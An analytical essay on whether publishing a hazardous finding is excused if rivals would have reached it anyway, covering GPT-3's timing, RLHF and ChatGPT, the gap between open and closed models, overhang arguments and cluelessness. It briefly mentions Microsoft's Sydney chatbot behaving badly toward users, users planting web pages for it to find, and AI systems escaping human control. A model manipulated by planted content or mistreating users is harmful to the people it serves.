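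Researchers have objected that the policy's wording is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said in the same Chinese report that the policy might prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a spokesman for the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue detailed guidance, which was due by mid-November, and set up the new reviews.

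Even if some of the work moves, the limits may still reduce the danger. The remaining risk, as a fraction of the original, is the share of the work that moves multiplied by how many times more dangerous it becomes. If a third of the banned work moves to laboratories that are twice as dangerous, the total risk falls by a third. If half of it moves to laboratories three times as dangerous, the risk rises by half. Nobody has good figures for either number, but researchers could use the first pause to estimate the share that moves. They could check how many of the experiments that the United States froze in 2014 had been published by somebody else by 2018.

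## How do forecasters estimate how far a publication moved a timeline?

AI developers release new language models every few weeks, and outsiders can run rival models on the same tests, so forecasters have a much fuller record to work from than anyone studying bird flu or horsepox. They use it in three main ways to estimate how much sooner something happened because of a publication. They can extend the trend from before the publication to see when it would have reached the same result, ask people in rival groups what they would otherwise have done, or estimate how much extra investment the publication attracted and convert the money into time.

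All three methods need an assumption that is hard to check. Extending a trend only works if whatever drove the trend would have continued without the publication. People in rival groups know what they did, but they have to guess what they would have done if they hadn't heard the news. Nobody knows very precisely how much progress an extra dollar buys.

### How early was GPT-3?

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. Like earlier language models, GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a text, but it was ten times the size of Microsoft's largest model and could do many things that smaller models couldn't. The paper convinced many readers that spending more on computing would keep making models better, and some researchers thought this lesson was more dangerous than the model.

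Ben Cottier estimated how early GPT-3 came as part of Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of how such models spread between developers. He began with a plot of the computing power used to train notable AI systems over the years. The average trend would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared.

But the most expensive system of its time is bound to be above the average. Systems that used about ten times as much computing power as the trend predicted were fairly common, and Google's chatbot Meena had done so in January 2020. Cottier therefore also checked when the trend would have reached a tenth of GPT-3's level, and got late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3 came out. For a third estimate, he used the opinion of a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher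 thought GPT-3 had probably led other laboratories to move in this direction about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

| Basis of the estimate | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computing power | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for a leader ten times above it | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier gave a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months.

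Allowing for a leader ten times above the trend cuts the estimate from 25 months to 2, so the trend must have risen about tenfold every 23 months. That gives a rough formula:

months early ≈ 25 − 23 × log₁₀(how many times above the trend a leader normally is)

A forecaster who thinks leaders normally use three times as much computing power as the trend would estimate that GPT-3 came 14 months early. Google's 2016 translation system used more than 300 times as much as the trend, and if that were normal, GPT-3 would have been almost three years late. Cottier reasonably excluded that system as too extreme, but he had to judge by eye what was normal, and the estimate depends heavily on that judgment.

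The interval of 5 to 17 months is probably too narrow. Cottier allowed an error of about ten months either way on each of the three estimates. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error on the weighted average is the square root of (0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)², or about six months. But two of the estimates use the same data and trend, so a mistake in the data or the trend would push both the same way. Cottier acknowledged that this should widen the interval. If those two errors always move together, it becomes about 3 to 19 months.

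More seriously, the interval meant to summarise the three estimates excludes two of them, 2 months and 25 months. Averaging makes sense for rough measurements of the same thing, but these two estimates disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what a leader normally does. If we instead treat the weights as the chance that each estimate is right, the 90 percent interval runs from GPT-3 being about six months late to 31 months early.

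### Surprise, influence and delay

Even a perfect version of this estimate would only measure how surprising GPT-3 was. A result can have a large or small effect on other developers whether it comes a year earlier than expected or exactly on time. Cottier's study contains several other intervals that are easy to confuse with the 11 months.

| What the interval measures | Months |
|---|---|
| How much earlier GPT-3 came than people would have expected | 11 (5 to 17) |
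| How much knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models | 6 (1 to 18) |
| How long another developer would have taken to make the discovery if OpenAI had not published | 6 (1 to 18) |
| Time until a rival trained a better model | 7 |
| Time until a company released the weights of an equally good model | 23 |

The better model was DeepMind's Gopher, which it trained in November and December 2020. If knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have come in about June 2021, 13 months after GPT-3. This fits badly with Cottier's other guess that, without OpenAI's papers, somebody else would have made the discovery within six months. Nobody is known to have trained an equivalent model that quickly even with the papers. The guesses may still be compatible, because "the discovery" could mean either a model as good as GPT-3 or the scaling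 laws behind it, which predict how much a model improves with size, data and computing power. Someone might have found the laws well before training the model. The intervals are also wide enough to allow almost anything between a month and a year and a half.

Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher researchers at DeepMind started on larger models soon afterwards because they wanted to use them for safety research. GPT-3 then sped up this work by adding what Irving called "an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether the push came from rumours before the paper, the paper itself or the excitement afterwards. Much of the excitement came only when people with access to the model began showing on Twitter what it could do. If that excitement caused the push, OpenAI could have published the same paper with less effect on DeepMind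 by giving fewer people access to the model.

Rivals may be further along than they have announced, because a lab can train a model long before publishing it. In August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper, no one had announced another conventional language model even a tenth as large. Some people arguing online about OpenAI concluded that no other company with enough money believed in scaling, and that models this large would not have been built for years without OpenAI. Others replied that companies were already building bigger models for ordinary commercial reasons, so OpenAI had sped things up by a few years at most. DeepMind finished training Gopher that December but didn't publish it until the following year.

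The 23 months until the release of OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3, don't measure acceleration either. Meta hadn't started for most of that time. Its project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published about four months later. Waiting also saved Meta money. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, mainly because chips had improved. Developers could also use free software for training large models, including programs from the chipmaker NVIDIA that were used in most of the projects he studied. NVIDIA's work, and not only GPT-3's paper, therefore contributed to what followed.

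How much GPT-3 helped a rival depended on what the rival lacked. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and the computers. According to Rethink Priorities, they were held back because they didn't realise how useful such models would be, and GPT-3 showed them. That knowledge was much less useful to people who couldn't afford to act on it. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, tried to copy GPT-3 with donated computing power and had not succeeded by the time of the study. So 23 months overestimates how far behind a rich company was and underestimates the gap for a volunteer group.

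OpenAI seems to have worried about being beaten to publication. It held the GPT-3 paper back for about four months, by Cottier's estimate, partly because of concerns about speeding up AI. A senior member of the company later said the wait was tense because a rival might have published first. Cottier thought it plausible that OpenAI, wanting to be first, had published earlier than it needed to, but he didn't have enough evidence to be confident.

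### What was ChatGPT worth in weeks?

Forecasters tried to convert investment into time in the dispute over RLHF, a method of training models on people's preferences that Paul Christiano had worked on as safety research. In 2023 Christiano defended that work by arguing that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' profits, and that other people would increasingly have done it as it became more valuable. He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

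Christiano's main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was like adding about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano's own guess was that a 2 to 5 percent rise in investment would speed up AI by a week or two, but he had an interest in a low number.

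Christiano and Habryka disagreed first about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. OpenAI had already released one model trained mainly by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF, and he had seen only modest differences between them. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and behaved like a conversational assistant, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka answered that RLHF was more flexible and made it easier to stop a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner.

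An apparent test of this came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved very badly with some users. Habryka took it as support for his view, because another commentator had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. But one commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find. The episode is weak evidence for either side, because Sydney differed in so many ways and its lack of RLHF was only a guess.

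The other factual disagreement was over replaceability. Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. For ChatGPT, he pointed to John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI had built it and who focused on reinforcement learning himself. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have refused to build it if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. He wanted examples of teams unconnected to Christiano's circle that had built RLHF systems. Anthropic was the only other company he knew of that had built its own, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

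This is the right kind of evidence to ask for, but even a version from DeepMind would have been doubtful evidence, because Irving had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models before he moved there. Habryka said that a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else doing RLHF. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his argument, but Christiano could explain it by saying that companies had little reason to bother with RLHF until it was worth money.

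On the money, the two were closer than they first appeared. Christiano initially found $10 billion unreasonable. When Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, some $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. A simple way to turn this into time is:

weeks saved ≈ 52 × (extra investment ÷ normal investment per year) × responsiveness

Responsiveness is the percentage by which progress speeds up when investment rises by 1 percent. If it is 1, an extra $10 billion saves between 1 and 2.6 weeks. If it is one-half, because the best ideas are already funded, the same money saves half as much time.

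Christiano estimated an acceleration of under a week if investment rose by 2 to 5 percent for a single year, and one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks for the release. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go much more directly into building very powerful AI, so each dollar would have the effect of perhaps three to five ordinary ones. Multiplying 1 to 2.6 weeks (2 to 5 percent of a year) by three to five gives 3 to 13 weeks, so this assumption accounts for most of the disagreement. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

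The estimate depends just as much on total investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure was badly inflated, and guessed that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion in 2023. That smaller total would make the estimated shift longer, because $10 billion would be a fifth of the year's investment and the formula would give ten weeks.

Christiano argued that it was also wrong to assume the $10 billion would never have come without ChatGPT. In his view, people had underestimated language models and would have realized it soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the excitement about language models forward by about 15 weeks, and powerful AI by much less, because AI progress also depends on other things.

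He also proposed a check on such estimates. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, OpenAI's founding, Google's decisions, better chips and many other things must get credit too, and the sum shouldn't exceed the amount by which AI investment could plausibly have varied. He later admitted that simple addition was too strict, because independent influences partly cancel out. A hundred events that each push investment up or down by $10 billion typically move the total by only $100 billion.

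Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF research deserves only part of the credit. He gave it at least half, which would be four weeks or more. That assumes nobody else would have developed RLHF in time for a similar product. If someone else was six months away, the effect would be much smaller.

### How quickly do rivals catch up now?

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts 130 days between R1 and the first closed model with an equal score. An openly released equal to o1-preview therefore appeared in about four months, compared with almost two years for GPT-3.

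The short gap between o1 and R1 doesn't by itself show how much o1's release accelerated openly available reasoning models. DeepSeek may already have been building a reasoning model, in which case R1 would have appeared at about the same time without o1. Or it may have started because o1 showed that the approach worked, in which case R1 might otherwise have come years later. A short gap shows that a rival was capable of the work, but forecasters also need to know when the rival started.

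The gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, in the summer of 2026, were the first open models capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. On that view, open models matched o1's scores in four months but took much longer to do the work customers would pay for.

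The gaps between the leading closed developers are tiny. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9. Both were released on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 156.6. If any one of the three companies had cancelled its model, a model about as capable would still have been available within two weeks. This is about as strong as the factual side of the anyway defense gets, although, as with Hinton's hundred researchers, it doesn't apply to all three companies together.

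Open models are further behind. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026, which it described as a slight widening in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Using a different index, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the 29 days that had passed brought the gap to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

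These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's range for the open model Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, an 11-point spread that exceeds the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. The estimated gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make the open models look better than they are. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities the models have.

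For a hazardous discovery, the gap in the dangerous ability itself is the better one to use. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at abilities relevant to attacking and defending computers. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If a company releases a closed model that is very good at breaking into computers and says criminals would have had a free one within three months, its estimate is probably too low. In seven months, a lot of people could repair their software.

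Even the right gap doesn't show what would have happened if the leaders had waited. Developers of open models can see what the closed ones do and can sometimes train on their answers. If the leaders had released nothing for a year, the followers might have arrived later too, still about five months behind. In that case, the leaders' actual releases brought the open models forward by up to a year. But the followers might instead have kept to their own timetable and overtaken the leaders' public releases during that year.

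### Can anyone be proved wrong?

Nobody can check Cottier's estimate of 11 months, because nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI kept GPT-3 to itself. But people who estimate acceleration also have to make smaller predictions, about how many people will use a product, how much money will follow or when a rival will publish, and those can be checked.

According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. If anyone at OpenAI had argued then that the release would change very little, they would probably have been relying on estimates of its use that were at least ten times too low.

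Extrapolated trends can fail just as badly. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days. The two used different indexes, but 93 days is far from zero. Dborin had been sceptical of the extrapolation because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. As a forecast, that average would also have been wrong, but by less.

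Researchers often misjudge how long their own projects will take. Christiano planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, but his team completed it in 2019. He later described his early timetable as about 2.5 times too optimistic. If researchers are similarly optimistic about their rivals, they will expect someone else to reach a result much sooner than anyone would, and the defense that it would have happened anyway will look stronger than it should.

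Writing these expectations down before publication would help a great deal. Habryka remembered Christiano saying years earlier that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, but added that he might be misremembering. A dated forecast would have settled what Christiano had predicted. Forecasters using a trend could also decide, before seeing the result, which data to use and how far above the trend line a leader normally is.

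A developer could go further and ask several forecasters, including some from outside the company, for two probabilities: the chance that a rival will match the result within a year if the developer publishes now, and the chance if it keeps quiet. The difference between them is the effect that the forecasters expect. Once the year is over, the developer can score whichever forecast applied to the choice it made, for instance with the Brier score:

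score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a rival matches the result and 0 if none does, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance of a match scores 0.01 if a rival matches the result and 0.81 if none does. After a few dozen such forecasts, it would be clear who habitually overestimates the chance of a match.

Nobody can score the forecast for the choice the developer didn't make. Comparing the findings a developer published with those it withheld doesn't solve this, because it tends to publish when it thinks rivals are close. One solution is to choose at random when the developer has no preference. Suppose a company has 40 minor findings and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to publish it at once or hold it for a year. If rivals match the published findings after five months on average and the withheld ones after nine, publishing sped rivals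 up by about four months. No company would toss a coin over something like GPT-3, and minor findings may spread differently from famous ones. Still, the results would show whose forecasts to trust when the stakes were higher.

Rivals could also leave better evidence of how close they were. AI developers could give a trusted body dated, sealed summaries of their unpublished results, to be opened after two years, just as structural biologists deposit their work in the Protein Data Bank before it becomes public. If DeepMind had deposited its plans for larger models in spring 2020, before GPT-3 came out, Cottier would not have had to guess how much of the work on Gopher was already under way.

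## How much harm does an earlier arrival do?

A publication that brings a danger forward by two years might do serious harm, or it might make people safer. The outcome depends mainly on how long people go without adequate defenses and who can use the dangerous knowledge during that time.

Suppose that once a danger has arrived, it has the same chance of causing a disaster every year until defenses are ready. Then:

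total risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^(years of exposure)

The table uses a yearly risk of 1 percent. Without the publication, the danger arrives in 2034 and defenses are ready in 2040.

| Effect of the publication | Danger arrives | Defenses ready | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2034 | 2040 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Brings the danger forward | 2032 | 2040 | 8 | 7.7% |
| Brings both forward | 2032 | 2037 | 5 | 4.9% |

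The acceleration is two years in both of the last two rows, but the total risk rises by nearly two percentage points in one and falls by about one point in the other. So even if we could estimate acceleration perfectly, we would know only how far one of the two dates moved.

Publication can also change the yearly risk. Suppose it lets one careful government develop the ability in 2032, at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and everyone else still gets it in 2034. The total risk is then 6.0 percent, barely higher than if nobody had published. Or suppose publication changes neither date but triples the number of groups able to attack, raising the yearly risk to 3 percent. The total risk is then 16.7 percent, even though publication caused no acceleration.

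Some dangers don't build up with time in this way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of danger in a model of an AI company. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in the world, and it grows with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the company moves, not how fast. An earlier arrival therefore adds months of state hazard but doesn't add to step hazard.

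An earlier arrival can still make each step more dangerous, because people have had less time to prepare. In Gan's main scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. Losing a year of that work would leave the hazard nearly 18 times as high as it would otherwise have been. But Gan fitted this rate to a forecasting group's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research is unproductive, losing a year of it matters much less.

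Waiting has its own dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs them against the one-off risk of launching a very powerful AI. If a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well, and another year of safety work would raise that to 82 percent, the proportional gain is 2.5 percent. Waiting the year is then worthwhile if other dangers carry a 1 percent risk of disaster in the meantime, but not if they carry a 3 percent risk.

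Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than any human might prevent many of those deaths. He finds that long delays are best for people now alive only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves neither very quickly nor very slowly. This calculation leaves out future generations, and his earlier work found that including them could justify very long delays.

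### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

A publication can bring forward both the danger and the defenses, because attackers and defenders read the same papers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe what determines which side gains more. They wrote after OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

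How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. The same is true for defenders, but they also need a remedy, enough people to work on it, and a cheap way to distribute it.

Software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

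Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research would often resemble the locks, because AI can exploit social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and a system that checked every call for fakes might require surveillance and raise many false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would worsen misuse more often in AI than in computer security. But defenders can still patch software, so publishing AI research on finding software flaws probably has a better balance of benefit to harm than publishing research on faking voices.

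### A state, a company and a lone attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe list three routes to counterfactual possession, in which an attacker gets the knowledge even if a particular researcher doesn't publish it. Attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's paper.

As in the horsepox dispute, the chance of this depends heavily on the attacker. A state may employ scientists as good as the discoverer. A large technology company may have the scientists and the computers but no reason to look for that particular finding. A lone attacker usually has neither the expertise nor the computers. The figures below are invented and assume a publication that includes an easy-to-use tool.

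| | Would have had the ability anyway | Has it after publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| Company | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Lone attacker | 1% | 40% | 39 points |

If there are 1,000 such lone attackers, the publication gives about 390 more of them the ability, while making almost no difference to any state. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors" when judging the risk. If the company is a defender instead, its 15 points are a benefit. But a company that would probably have found the knowledge by itself gains little protection from reading about it.

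The people who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Without the tool, the lone attacker in the table might gain nothing from the knowledge, and the company might gain the most. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled people, and the weights of a trained model help those who can't afford to train one.

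Two master's students at Brown University tested the anyway defense by building and publishing their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make withholding the original futile. Their success was good evidence about people with their skills and resources, but much weaker evidence about people who could never have trained the model. Those people could now download the students' version.

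Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers deciding whether to publish to ignore the chance that another group will publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Anyone estimating the harm afterwards still has to consider whether another group would have published. But the advice helps keep "it would have happened anyway" from becoming self-fulfilling, with each group publishing because it expects another to.

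Often only a few people have a new ability at first. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses "adaptation buffer" for the time between knowing that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and bad actors being able to get it. The cost of matching an AI system falls quickly, and within a couple of years something that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip. During the buffer, power companies could improve their security and governments could stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "societal adaptation" for any such effort to reduce the harm expected once an ability has spread to a given extent.

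An earlier discovery can lengthen the buffer. If a company develops an ability in 2032 instead of 2034, and the public gets it in 2035 either way, defenders have three years to prepare instead of one. But if the company's rivals stay a fixed time behind it, public access also comes two years sooner and the buffer stays the same. Toner admits that a buffer might be too short if several dangers arrived together, or if a new technique suddenly improved the hacking ability of models the public already had. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

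### Would a delay make the arrival more sudden?

The overhang argument is that delay can be dangerous because related inputs pile up. If developers can then use them all at once, the technology arrives later but more suddenly, and people have less time to adapt. Someone who brought it forward may therefore have made people safer.

Sam Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one. A passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* adds that an earlier start seemed more likely to make the transition slow, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Narayanan argues similarly that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading makes the eventual shocks more sudden.

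A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated how much the largest AI training run would jump in size after a three-year pause. Better chips would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power, and better algorithms would multiply that by another 64. If developers also doubled their spending each year, the largest run would effectively be about 32,000 times bigger. The essay argues that a pause would slow all these inputs, since chipmakers, investors and students would expect less from AI. If each input doubled half as often, the run would be about 180 times bigger. The commenter answered that people would keep buying chips for video games and for running existing models.

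How much research a pause would slow depends on what the pause covers. Another commenter thought that pausing only the largest training runs would leave most of the overhang problem, because nearly all other research would continue.

A large stock also has to be usable quickly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a sudden jump happens only if the restriction ends abruptly and developers can catch up with where they would have been. They may not be able to skip several sizes of training run, because they learn from each run how to do the next. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 because of the war and then began rising extremely rapidly in 1963, when drivers could use jet engines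 developed for aircraft. Even then, it didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

The search is only moderate evidence against overhangs, because outside events seldom halt a technology while its inputs keep improving. Also, many companies would be eager to resume AI training, whereas hardly anyone needed a faster record-breaking car. But the search suggests that we shouldn't expect an overhang by default.

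Even if there is an overhang, an earlier start helps only if it lengthens the stage when time is most valuable. Suppose that without a publication, AI would take ten years to become nearly dangerous and two more to become dangerous. With it, the first stage takes seven years and the second takes four, so the danger arrives a year sooner. Researchers lose three years of the first stage but gain two of the second, when they can study nearly dangerous systems. The exchange is worthwhile if a year in the second stage is worth more than one and a half in the first. If the second stage still takes only two years, they lose three years and gain nothing.

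The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* doubts that an early start would make the change gradual. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon design more efficient successors. And if training takes the most computing power, finishing it would free the hardware to run many copies. The page also points out that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware. A comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* puts OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion. This expansion is a good reason to doubt how much the overhang argument influenced OpenAI, but the argument could still be right.

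Two recent models suggest that an overhang can exist without making delay harmful. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time the trailing side would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than 6 during a two-year pause that both sides respect. Yet the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with the pause and 80 percent with a race. In a version with slower AI development, the figures are 26 and 87 percent.

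In Gan's model, the accumulated computing power could even be useful. If computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, provided that safety research is productive enough and a rule stops the company from using all its computing power to go faster. Both models assume how dangerous the AI would be, so the percentages matter less than the comparison between them.

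Inputs can also accumulate in biology. If someone withholds a method for assembling a virus and another person publishes it ten years later, DNA synthesis will be cheaper and many more people will be able to use the method immediately. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on whether vaccines and screening of DNA orders have improved enough to outweigh that added danger.

### Changes in what arrives

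An act that hardly changes when a technology arrives can still change which version people get. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, arriving two weeks early adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the total risk. But the effect can be much larger if two groups are two weeks apart with different designs, and the first to arrive becomes the standard for 20 years. If the first group's design has a yearly risk of 1 percent and the second's has half that, the total risk over those 20 years is 18.2 percent instead of 9.5 percent. The first group could truthfully say it sped up the technology by only two weeks, but almost all of the added harm would come from its design becoming the standard.

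This can happen because people build other things around whatever comes first. The Ash Center at Harvard argues that companies often push a technology into existing systems early to make it indispensable. The further this goes, the harder it is to undo, even if the technology works badly.

Norms can also depend on which case comes first. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision borrowed from the same field to argue for publishing everything. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that those ideas suit flaws that someone can patch. If the first alarming AI model had been one that helped people make viruses, researchers might have borrowed biologists' more cautious habits.

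A temporary response to a danger can leave lasting institutions. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the following year replaced the suspension with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but according to AI Impacts the rules are still stricter than before the suspension. Bostrom worries that an AI pause could have worse lasting effects. For instance, it might exempt national security and so move the work to the military, or create a powerful enforcement body that outlasts its purpose.

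Changes in the direction of research are hard to predict, and they can be good. One commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* wrote that pausing the largest training runs might push researchers towards new designs that are harder to control than language models, whose reasoning people can partly read. The commenter also suggested that a pause might instead lead researchers to build more on existing language models, which the commenter considered the best chance of making AI safe.

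### When the long-run effect is unknown

Even if historians knew exactly how much a publication had changed when a technology arrived, and what else had changed in the process, they still might not know whether the publication's effects over the following centuries were good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) begins with someone helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, so some of them conceive different children. Such effects don't fade with time, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly. Over centuries, they will almost certainly matter more than the help itself. But not helping her is just as likely to lead to a future dictator as helping her is, so the unforeseeable effects don't change which choice has the better expected consequences.

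Greaves thinks other cases are harder because there are reasons to expect one choice to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that saves children from malaria. Its work probably also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and others that it is bad, and they aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

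Bringing a powerful technology forward seems to be one of the harder cases to judge. It may reduce an overhang, deliver cures sooner and put a more careful group in charge, but it may also leave less time for safety research, start a race and entrench a bad design. Knowing that the technology arrived 11 months early rather than 5 or 17 doesn't help much in weighing these effects.

A range of probabilities can describe such uncertainty. Someone might consider any figure from 40 to 60 percent reasonable for the chance that an earlier arrival improves the distant future. If the possible gains and losses are equally large, some of those figures favor acceleration and others favor delay. Greaves tentatively prefers the view that there is then no definite answer to whether either choice is permissible. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case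 fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

People can still judge the near-term risk. If a publication raises the risk of a disaster before 2040 from 5.9 to 7.7 percent, the people alive then are in more danger, whatever happens in later centuries. Greaves herself notes that decisions about wars, taxes and careers have the same structure as her harder cases, and most people make them without feeling paralysed.

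This reply supports only the narrow claim that the publication put particular people at greater risk. The discoverer can't rebut that claim by saying that the distant future is unpredictable, since a reckless driver could say the same. The reply doesn't show that the publication made the whole future worse, because long-run benefits could still outweigh the near-term harm. But the near-term estimate is better evidence about the long run when the disaster is human extinction, because there would be no later generations for whom things might turn out better.

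## Does the defense excuse the discoverer?

A discoverer may be right that a rival would have published the same finding in the same form at almost the same time. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this excuses anyone, often using a weapons scientist as the example.

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist who opposes chemical warfare, can take a job in a weapons laboratory that would otherwise go to a keener colleague. Williams makes the job hard to refuse: George is in poor health and can't find other work, and the strain of his wife having to work is hurting their small children.

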